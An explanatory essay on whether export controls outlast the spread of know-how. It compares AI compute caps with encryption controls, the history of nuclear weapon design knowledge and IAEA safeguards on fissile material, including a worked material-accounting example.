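# Nuclear material, encryption and AI compute: when controls outlast the spread of know-how

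## What it means for a control to outlast the spread of know-how

Governments have often tried to keep a technology from others after the knowledge behind it had spread, with very mixed results. Scientists in many countries worked out how to design a nuclear weapon within decades of the first one, but controls on fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that every nuclear weapon needs, still largely hold. The United States also restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can recover it, but had mostly given up by 2000, once anyone with an ordinary computer could run the software. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the chips that companies use to build advanced AI, and some researchers want treaties to limit how much computing power anyone can put into a single AI system.

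The usual legal instrument in all these cases is the export control, which requires a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country. One list can cover a machine, a program and a set of drawings, but in practice these are very different to control.

### Know-how, inputs and products

Know-how is the knowledge needed to make something. Part of it is explicit, written down in papers, blueprints or source code. The rest is tacit, the skill people gain by doing the work. A controlled input is a physical thing that a government restricts because nobody can make the finished product without it. The finished product is the weapon, the encryption program or the trained AI model.

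Explicit know-how is hard to control because it is so easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call this the "copy problem" in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*: once someone has downloaded a paper, they can pass it on indefinitely, even if the original host takes it down. Economists would call published ideas non-excludable and non-rival, meaning that the owner cannot keep others from using them and one person's use leaves just as much for the next. A machine is both excludable and rival. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and nobody else can use it while it is busy with one user's calculation.

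Governments' tools against copying, mainly intellectual property law, contracts and criminal law, work poorly across borders. Sastry and colleagues also worry that such rules mostly bind law-abiding and domestic actors, while foreign ones carry on.

Tacit know-how spreads more slowly because it travels with people, so controls on knowledge last longer than the copy problem alone would suggest. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that a large stock of computing power does not guarantee a powerful model, because training one is hard engineering that requires talented researchers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says the small number of people who can advance the frontier might help a government that wanted to restrict research. But people are hard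 to control, because their skill is difficult to measure and because privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what a state may do.

Lost control over know-how is also very hard to regain. Barnett rates the ways a government could lose control of AI by how hard they are to reverse. Losing track of existing chips is rated "difficult" to reverse, since a state could still search for them, though doing so would be politically very damaging. Progress in algorithms is rated "almost impossible" to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method that others have already learned.

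The finished product can fall on either side of this line. Each nuclear weapon needs its own fissile material, whereas a trained AI model is a file that can be copied. The file consists mostly of weights, the numbers the model learned in training that determine its outputs. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary drive. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download, copy and run the model (an "open-weight" model). Others keep them private, but a thief or an insider could still copy them.

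Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A control on chips is therefore most effective before the model exists. Afterwards, a government would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy, and a state that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Barnett concludes that preventing the training would be much easier than containing the result, which seems right as long as training takes so many more chips than running.

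The comparison between chips and fissile material also needs some care here, because a chip processes data and so has more in common with a centrifuge that enriches uranium than with the uranium, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike a bomb, which contains its fissile material, a model does not contain the chips used to train it. Seizing the chips after training therefore does not take the model away, and chips that have finished one training run can be used for the next.

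### Compute, chips and caps

AI compute is the computing power used for training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and for inference, in which the trained model answers questions or does tasks. AI also requires data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues compared these ingredients on four properties that matter to a regulator, namely how easily an outsider can detect them, exclude others from them and measure them, and how few suppliers they have. Compute rated "high" on all four. Algorithms rated "low" on detection and exclusion, and trained models rated "low" on detection and only "medium" on exclusion. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, by researchers making a case for governing compute. The ordering is still hard to dispute, because the largest training sites fill industrial buildings and draw as much power as a town.

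The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP counts the total work done, while FLOP per second, often written FLOP/s or FLOPS, measures how fast hardware can do it. The names are nearly the same, but confusing the two quantities makes most policy proposals meaningless. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states over AI, treats the first as a stock and the second as a flow, like the water in a bath and the rate at which the tap runs.

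The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, or close to 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, one H100 performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and sixteen would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP is a thousand times larger, so the same sixteen chips would need about twenty years, while 16,000 chips could do it in about a week. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so the true times would be longer.

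The H100 is an AI chip, a processor built for large AI workloads in data centres. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many calculations at once. Analysts often convert other models into "H100-equivalents" so that they can add up a mixed stock. Sastry and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were AI chips.

A compute cap is a legal limit on the compute that goes into one training run, or on the compute that anyone may hold outside monitored sites. The first kind limits FLOP and the second limits hardware, usually by its speed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives examples of both, though its FLOP limit applies to each actor over a period rather than to each run. An actor might be allowed 10^21 FLOP a month, for example, or hardware totalling 5,000 trillion operations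 per second, which would permit five H100s. A regulator might want a hardware limit as well as a FLOP limit because, as the nineteen-year calculation shows, limiting hardware makes a secret forbidden run impractically slow. Caps can also vary in strictness. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, distinguishes thresholds above which a treaty would prohibit an activity from lower ones above which it would require a licence or monitoring.

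The concern behind controls on AI compute is what the resulting model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, states a preference for limiting training by the capabilities of the trained system, but limits compute instead because it is available as a proxy. The problem with this proxy is that the relation between compute and capability keeps changing.

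### Why a fixed cap loosens

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a given AI capability. It rises as researchers find better methods and data. It is separate from the price of hardware, which determines how many operations a dollar buys. Cheaper chips put a given number of FLOP within reach of more people, including people who intend to ignore a cap on FLOP, but they do not change what the cap allows.

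Pilz and colleagues write the relation as *p* = *f*(*b*), where *b* is the compute budget in FLOP, *p* is the performance of the resulting model and *f* represents the algorithms of the day. As algorithms improve, the same *b* gives a higher *p*. If a law fixes *b*, the best model that anyone may lawfully train therefore gets better every year, which the paper calls the "performance effect". The smallest budget that reaches a given *p* also shrinks, so more and more actors can afford that level of performance, which the paper calls the "access effect". A regulator that wants to hold *p* at some level would therefore need a falling compute cap, lowered over time to offset gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the compute that a dangerous capability requires, a cap that sat just below the old requirement is now almost twice the new one, and the regulator has to halve it to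 restore the original margin. Published estimates of the speed of these gains differ widely, but the direction is not in doubt. The cap cannot fall forever, though. Barnett writes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) give a good but limited reply to this in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. They point out that better algorithms also help the largest users of compute. As long as bigger training runs keep producing better models, the most capable models will probably come from a few very large developers, whom a government can find and regulate. A control on compute could therefore still restrict access to the most advanced capabilities after it has stopped restricting access to last year's.

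How reassuring this is depends on the danger. The gap in capability matters most to a government that mainly fears falling behind a rival. But if it fears a model that can help someone make a pathogen, the absolute level of capability matters, because that model is no less dangerous when a better one exists elsewhere. The better model might help with defence, but Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, including biotechnology, may greatly favour the attacker.

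### The test for each case

The same test applies to nuclear material, encryption, supercomputers and AI chips. After the know-how spread, could a government still keep the controlled item from a determined actor, for how long, and with how much burden on everyone else?

The word "determined" matters because almost any control stops a casual buyer. A determined buyer smuggles, rents access abroad, or buys products just below the legal threshold. Sastry and colleagues expect chip buyers to do all three. They add that an actor without the best chips can use more of the worse ones, and that a large country can try to build its own supply chain.

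The burden on everyone else includes lost trade, slower innovation, intrusions on privacy, leaks of commercial secrets to and from the regulator, and the power given to whoever decides who may compute. With AI chips this burden starts small, because so few chips are involved. Sastry and colleagues want to keep it small by leaving consumer-scale computing out of the controls. That is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with a cap that has to keep falling, because a control that tracks a fixed capability will eventually reach consumer machines. Sastry and colleagues accept that many capabilities, including risky ones, will become achievable on "ungovernable" compute, and that society will have to use the time before then to build defences.

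The answers to the test fall into three rough grades. A control prevents if a determined actor does not get the thing for as long as the control stands. It delays if the actor gets the thing years later than it otherwise would have. It only adds expense if the actor gets the thing at about the same time but spends more. The same control can stop a small group, delay a middling state by a decade and only add expense for a great power, so a grade means little without specifying the actor. Prevention is also always provisional, because a control that has held for fifty years may still fail, in which case it only delayed the actor.

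Delay can be more valuable than it seems. Pilz and colleagues argue that the protective measures a society can take depend on how long others need to acquire a harmful capability after the first developer discovers it. Some current proposals aim only for delay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies shift compute away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent disaster and want governments to spend the year setting up something more durable. The value of such a delay depends almost entirely on whether someone uses it.

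Nuclear material and encryption are the cases people usually cite, but two cases are not enough to show that controls on physical things last and controls on software fail. These two differ in nearly every other respect as well, including how many people had a legitimate use for the thing, how many countries could supply it, how much money could be made selling it and how frightening the worst outcome was. Any of those differences could explain the results as well as physicality does. The two cases are also a poor sample because they are famous partly for having turned out so differently.

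Two less familiar cases help to distinguish between the explanations. Uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 for reactor fuel or weapons, is an entirely physical process, but it became cheaper and easier to hide over time. Supercomputers were physical too. Governments controlled their export with a numerical performance threshold while ordinary computers kept getting faster, which makes those rules the closest precedent for a compute cap. Four cases are still very few, but if physical inputs were all that mattered, controls on enrichment and supercomputers should have held as well as the controls on fissile material.

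## How knowledge of nuclear weapon design spread, 1945 to today

The physics of nuclear weapons is widely known, and so is a basic paper design for a fission weapon, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Knowledge of the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that a fission explosion sets off, has spread less, and the skill needed to build either weapon has spread much less. The usual account, that the knowledge got out but the material didn't, is therefore only partly true of the knowledge. The United States also gave away some of that knowledge on purpose.

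### What the United States published and what it kept

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the Manhattan Project, its secret wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, head of the physics department at Princeton, wrote the history, and President Truman approved its release. The British disliked the idea of releasing it, and some people objected that it would help the Soviet Union too much.

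Smyth (1945) wrote in the *Smyth Report* that citizens could make wise policy only if they had the facts, and that scientists and engineers would have to explain those facts to everyone else. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, wrote in the foreword that the book contained everything the public could know for now, and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2017), in an essay also titled *The Smyth Report*, compares the report to a declassification guide for the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on the bomb. Groves feared that without a clear boundary the secrets would leak one by one, so he released some information to protect the rest.

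He chose fairly well what to reveal. Under the security rules, a fact could go into the book only if it was already known, was pretty obvious or had no real bearing on producing bombs. Basic physics passed this test easily, but most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering did not. Wellerstein thinks professional pride also contributed to the book's emphasis on physics, since physicists wrote and edited it. The countries that built bombs later had most of their trouble with the engineering.

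Congress then wrote the boundary into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category of information called "restricted data". The 1954 rewrite of the act kept the category and defined it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Restricted data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas ordinary secrecy begins when an official decides to classify a document. The government has applied this rule even to information that private citizens worked out for themselves. The 1946 act also ended nuclear collaboration with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

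In June 1945, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description and detailed diagram of the American bomb, as MacKenzie (1996) recounts in *Knowing Machines*. Fuchs was a German refugee in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Later that year a few trusted Soviet scientists under Yuli Khariton received his material. They were working on their own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one.

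The Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, even though Stalin gave the project enormous priority. This suggests that the design was not most of the effort. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the design laboratory, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Khariton had a motive to play down what he owed to a spy, but the four years are consistent with his account. The espionage and the *Smyth Report* clearly did help the Soviet team learn what had worked, so it could pursue fewer approaches at once.

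### The Nth Country Experiment

Between May 1964 and April 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, the second American weapons laboratory, tried to find out how far a country could get toward a bomb without spies. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what a few capable physicists could do with unclassified sources and no knowledge of nuclear weapons. Analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever state might get the bomb next.

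The National Security Archive (2025), a research group, describes the experiment and publishes newly declassified records of it. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both recent PhDs, began the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use open literature and unclassified computing support but had to avoid all classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that a raised eyebrow might give away an answer. The weapon had to have a "militarily significant" yield, and a small number of them had to be enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations. The physicists chose the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because they found it more interesting. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

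The laboratory had expected the experiment to last one year. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967, but nobody built the device. Dobson and Selden learned the result only after their last briefing, when James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

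This is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy could not stop a competent government from designing a basic fission weapon, but it does not show that anyone could design one. Asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They also had Livermore's library and computers, and they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

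The physicists needed security clearances even though the project used no secrets, because whatever they designed would be classified from the moment they created it. In the records released in 2025, the Department of Energy had still blacked out the list of public sources they used. There is some sense in this, because although the publications are in libraries, a list of the few that turned out to matter would save a reader a lot of time.

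### The *Progressive* case

In 1979, a federal court had to decide whether putting public facts together could breach secrecy. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials asked them to let the government rewrite the parts that contained restricted data, but the editors refused. The court temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

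In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren accepted that some of the information was already public, but found that the article contained vital concepts that were not. In affidavits reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the defence argued that many competent scientists, in America or abroad, could reach the same concepts from public documents and ordinary reasoning.

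Warren's best argument, which held whoever was right about that, was that the article might help a medium-sized nation avoid blind alleys and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," since it takes a large industry and a group of very capable scientists, but he thought the time saved could be critical with a weapon of this kind. He noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb twenty-six years after the first American one. He also considered wrongful censorship the less serious mistake, because the magazine could publish later but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

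The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. It bound only Morland, the magazine and its editors, so it did not stop anyone else who could work out the same information. Other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopaedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. The magazine had opposed dropping the case because it wanted a ruling, according to its own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*. No appeal court decided whether the restricted data rule could constitutionally silence a private citizen.

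The lawsuit probably did more to spread the information than the article alone would have. MacKenzie writes that it drew attention to Morland's guesses and in effect confirmed some of them. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union looked for more information and found a weapons report, declassified by mistake, in the public stacks of the Los Alamos library. Government lawyers conceded that some of the material they had filed in secret was more sensitive than Morland's article, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report on their motion to dismiss. To persuade a judge that a fact is dangerous, a government has to confirm that it is correct. The Federation of American Scientists told Warren that similar conflicts would arise over other technologies, and proposals to restrict the publication of AI research would raise the same difficulty.

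Warren feared that publication would speed up the spread of hydrogen bombs. Since 1979, only two more countries, India and North Korea, have claimed to have tested one, so either the article mattered little or other obstacles mattered much more.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that leaks of this kind could never spread everything a bomb-maker needs, because much of the knowledge is tacit. They concluded that, contrary to the common view, nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. Skill fades when nobody practises it, so after a gap of perhaps two generations, a country with all the old documents might have to reinvent much of the weapon.

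Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join, saying that designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the first plans for the laboratory, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. One reason was a serious surprise in the physics in 1944, when the scientists found that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simpler design they had planned for it and had to turn to a harder one. But many of the most demanding problems were in practical engineering, which the physicists had badly underestimated.

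MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers described their work as closer to an art than a science. Even with the best computer models, a prediction within 25% of the actual explosive yield counted as pretty good, and designers used their judgement where the models fell short. A new recruit with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried and failed to put everything into a classified textbook.

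Then there is the record of later programmes. The dates below are MacKenzie and Spinardi's, and several are approximate.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Known help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description and diagram |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
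| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet papers |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Unclear |

Every later programme took longer than the first, although the people running it knew that a bomb was possible. The British probably had the best start. More than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could skip most of the American work. In 1944, British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 it had over 5,000, including more than 1,000 working on the weapon, and the British still had to change the design they had meant to copy. According to American officials, Pakistan received a tested design from China and needed several years to master it. Iraq bought equipment and software from Western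 companies, but it was short of skilled people and had no weapon by 1991, after about fifteen years.

There are good objections to this argument, several of which MacKenzie and Spinardi raise themselves. The most damaging is that nearly all these countries were making fissile material as well as designing a weapon, so the dates cannot show which task delayed them. An Israeli air raid also destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them an interest in saying that their judgement was irreplaceable, although colleagues who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. Most of the designers had worked on modern weapons with narrow margins for error, and an older, heavier design tolerates more error. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from fission weapons to hydrogen bombs took that step faster than it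 had, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters less once a country has its first bomb.

Skill can also come from other fields, including civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives. Machines can replace some of it. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows proliferation rather than stopping it, which seems about right.

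The claim that the knowledge could be lost altogether is plausible but untested, because no nuclear state has stopped weapons work for two generations and then tried to restart it. The claim has supporters in research on disarmament. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

### What secrecy bought in years

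The Nth Country report gives a rough idea of how much more a weapon requires than a paper design. The design took three physicists about three person-years. According to the National Security Archive, an appendix put the cost of a reactor and processing plants at about $60 million in the dollars of the time, with running costs of around $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred. Most of the expense was for making plutonium. The country would also need explosives plants, workshops and people who could use them.

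A government can do the design work while it builds the reactor. Secrecy about the design therefore delays the first bomb only if the design takes longer than producing the material, and three person-years of design work would fit easily within any of the programmes in the table. France, with no known help, took as long as Britain did with its Los Alamos veterans. The two countries differed in too many ways for this to prove much, but it is hard to find a case where secrecy about the basic design clearly delayed a determined state by more than a year or two.

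Lack of skill probably caused more delay. Livermore is the most useful case because it could draw on American stocks of fissile material and had access to Los Alamos's documents. It opened in September 1952, and its first two tests failed in 1953. Its first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. Livermore had deliberately tried new designs, so a laboratory willing to copy existing ones might have been quicker, though Pakistan's experience suggests not by much. A government can prolong this kind of delay by keeping specialists from working abroad, although secrecy laws did not create it. Dennis writes that Iran appears to have got round its lack of skill by bringing in a former Soviet weapons scientist.

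A few years matters little to a state that must spend five or ten making its own material. It would matter far more to a state or terrorist group that could buy or steal the material, because design and skill would be the only obstacles left. Looking back after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Selden thought that a terrorist group could build a weapon if it had real technical ability and a lot of resources.

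## How fissile material is accounted for and inspected

Someone who can design a bomb but cannot make plutonium or highly enriched uranium has to get the material from a government that can. Preventing this depends on guards and fences, which each government provides for itself, and on accurate records of how much material exists and where it is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, checks those records in most countries, and calls these checks safeguards. Inspectors cannot stop a government from seizing its own material, but they can make it likely that other governments find out in time to respond, which may deter the attempt.

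Most countries accept safeguards as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. The treaty lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep their weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire a weapon and to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

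The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states on 30 June 2025, but the strictest rules apply to the states with the least material. India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspection only of particular plants and materials. The five recognised nuclear weapon states each offer a list of facilities, and the IAEA chooses some of them to inspect.

### How much material matters

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses the term "significant quantity" for the amount of missing material that should worry inspectors. This is roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The glossary also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts. The last column below shows how soon inspectors usually aim to detect a loss.

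| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Either material inside spent reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

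The conversion times are short because they assume the state has already built and tested everything else. But a monthly check would come too late to catch a state that could use diverted metal within ten days. The one-month goal is probably a compromise between what would be safe and what inspectors can manage.

In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the official quantities were several times too high. If they were right, a state could divert enough for a weapon even if the IAEA met its target. According to Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025), the US Department of Energy's figure for plutonium is half the IAEA's. The two figures need not agree, because they rest on different assumptions about the adversary, but the lower American figure makes the critics' argument hard to dismiss.

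The IAEA says the quantities allow for material lost in processing and are used to plan inspections. It does not present them as the minimum a weapon could need. Moore adds a practical reason to keep them. Halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money, so any change would start a political fight among its members. He accepts that there may be a "hole" in the system. The critics seem to have the stronger technical argument, and the best argument for keeping the current figures is the cost of more inspections.

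Whether a control can last depends more on the size of this disagreement than on who is right. A chain reaction continues only if enough of the neutrons from each split atom go on to split others, and in a small piece of material too many escape through the surface. A bomb therefore needs a minimum amount of material, which depends on nuclear properties nobody can change. A skilled designer can manage with less than a novice, but the range is fairly narrow, and even the critics want figures only several times lower. The IAEA has used the same uranium figures since at least 1980, and they still mean about what they meant then. Nobody has found a comparable minimum on which to base a limit on FLOP.

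### From declaration to the Security Council

Each state first declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, describes the design of every plant that handles it, and keeps this information up to date. The full procedures begin once uranium is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel, so they do not cover mines or ore. A state without nuclear weapons may take material out of safeguards to fuel a naval reactor, such as a submarine's, provided it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and does not use the material for weapons while it is outside safeguards.

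The operator of each plant then keeps books on the nuclear material that enters or leaves, and periodically measures all of it on site. Inspectors compare the books with the state's reports, count items and measure a sample themselves. This is fairly easy at an ordinary power reactor, because the fuel comes in large assemblies with serial numbers. If one is missing, someone has made a mistake or taken it.

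Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal is a tag that should show whether anyone has opened a container, so an inspector who finds it intact has less need to measure the contents again. For example, some reactors run for eighteen months between refuellings, and inspectors can leave the fuel in a sealed core uncounted until the operator next opens it. Cameras are more useful where staff have to keep moving things, such as in spent fuel pools.

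These devices make simple forms of cheating harder. The glossary's examples include replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. Inspectors also make some visits at random and at short notice. The operation is modest for a worldwide control. In 2024 the IAEA carried out just over 3,000 field checks at more than 1,300 facilities.

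If the IAEA cannot resolve a problem, the matter goes to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. Under Article XII.C of the agency's statute, the board can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Those five are also the states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

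This last step can be very slow, as it was with Iran. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, as its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) restates. Its board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to a later board resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), but did not vote to report Iran to the Security Council until September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia and China against, so the Arms Control Association thought the Council unlikely to act (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Two months later, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

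### Why a large plant is hard to check

The most difficult plants to check are those that reprocess spent fuel, which dissolve it in acid to separate out the plutonium. Nobody can count a liquid the way they count fuel assemblies, so the operator has to measure it, and every measurement is slightly wrong. The IAEA calls the gap between the books and the measured stock "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

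MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock that the operator measures at the end. The first three give the amount that should be there. The glossary gives an expected error, expressed as a standard deviation, of 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant. If a plant has diverted nothing, the difference between the amount that should be there and PE should fall within one standard deviation of zero about two-thirds of the time.

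Here are invented accounts for two plants over one year. As a simplification, the expected error is 1% of the plutonium that came in.

| | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the beginning (PB) | 10 kg | 500 kg |
| Came in (X) | 100 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Went out (Y) | 95 kg | 7,900 kg |
| Should be there | 15 kg | 600 kg |
| Measured at the end (PE) | 14.2 kg | 560 kg |
| Unaccounted for (MUF) | 0.8 kg | 40 kg |
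| Expected error | 1 kg | 80 kg |

At the small plant, a discrepancy of 0.8 kg is an ordinary error, while a loss of 8 kg would be eight times the expected error and very hard to miss. The large plant cannot account for 40 kg, or five significant quantities, but this is also an ordinary error, since an honest operator there should expect a discrepancy at least this large, in either direction, in more than half of all years.

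If the inspectors want no more than one false alarm in twenty years, they have to ignore any shortfall below about 1.65 standard deviations. A loss must then reach about 3.3 standard deviations before they have a 95% chance of detecting it. That is 3.3 kg at the small plant and 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities, at the large one. The large plant is realistic in size, since Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year.

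Closing the books every month helps detect a sudden loss, because only about 670 kg comes in each month and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. It helps much less against someone who takes a little at a time. An instrument that reads slightly high this month will probably read slightly high next month, so some errors add up over the year instead of cancelling out. Better instruments would also help. The 1% figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better, but even a 0.2% error would be 16 kg a year, or two significant quantities.

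Accounting alone therefore cannot show that nobody has taken a bomb's worth of plutonium from a large reprocessing plant. The IAEA must also rely on other evidence, including cameras, seals and checks that the pipes and tanks match the declared design. The system is workable largely because few such plants exist outside the nuclear-armed states. Japan is the only state without nuclear weapons that has built one on an industrial scale. If twenty countries had them, safeguards would give much less assurance, however hard the inspectors worked.

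### How failures changed the rules

Governments have mostly strengthened these controls after something went wrong. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India called the test a peaceful explosion, and it had not broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had never joined. Since the treaty offered no remedy, the main exporting countries began to coordinate their sales in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They have published their common guidelines through the IAEA since 1978.

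The guidelines now have two parts. One covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and reprocessing plants, which members should export to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. The other covers "dual-use" goods, industrial products that could also make a major contribution to a weapons programme. The group has no inspectors and its guidelines are not a treaty, so members can make exceptions. In 2008 they exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

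Iraq exposed a worse problem, because it had joined the treaty and IAEA inspectors had regularly visited its declared sites without finding a violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the earlier inspectors had been visiting. One of Iraq's methods was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used and the United States had later given up as inefficient. In 1990 Iraq had also begun a rushed attempt to recover highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted it.

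The earlier inspectors mainly had to check that what Iraq declared was correct, and they had little means of checking that it was complete, so they had not necessarily done their job badly. The suppliers responded by adding the dual-use guidelines in 1992. The IAEA began reforms in 1993 that led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept. A state with a protocol tells the IAEA about its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of sensitive equipment. It also gives inspectors short-notice access to more places, where they can wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium.

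By mid-2025, 144 states had additional protocols in force, including 138 with safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In those 138 states, the IAEA can assess whether all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It calls a finding that it does the "broader conclusion". The IAEA had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating the other 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), delivered to the board in June 2026. For states without a protocol, the IAEA can usually confirm only that declared material remains in peaceful use.

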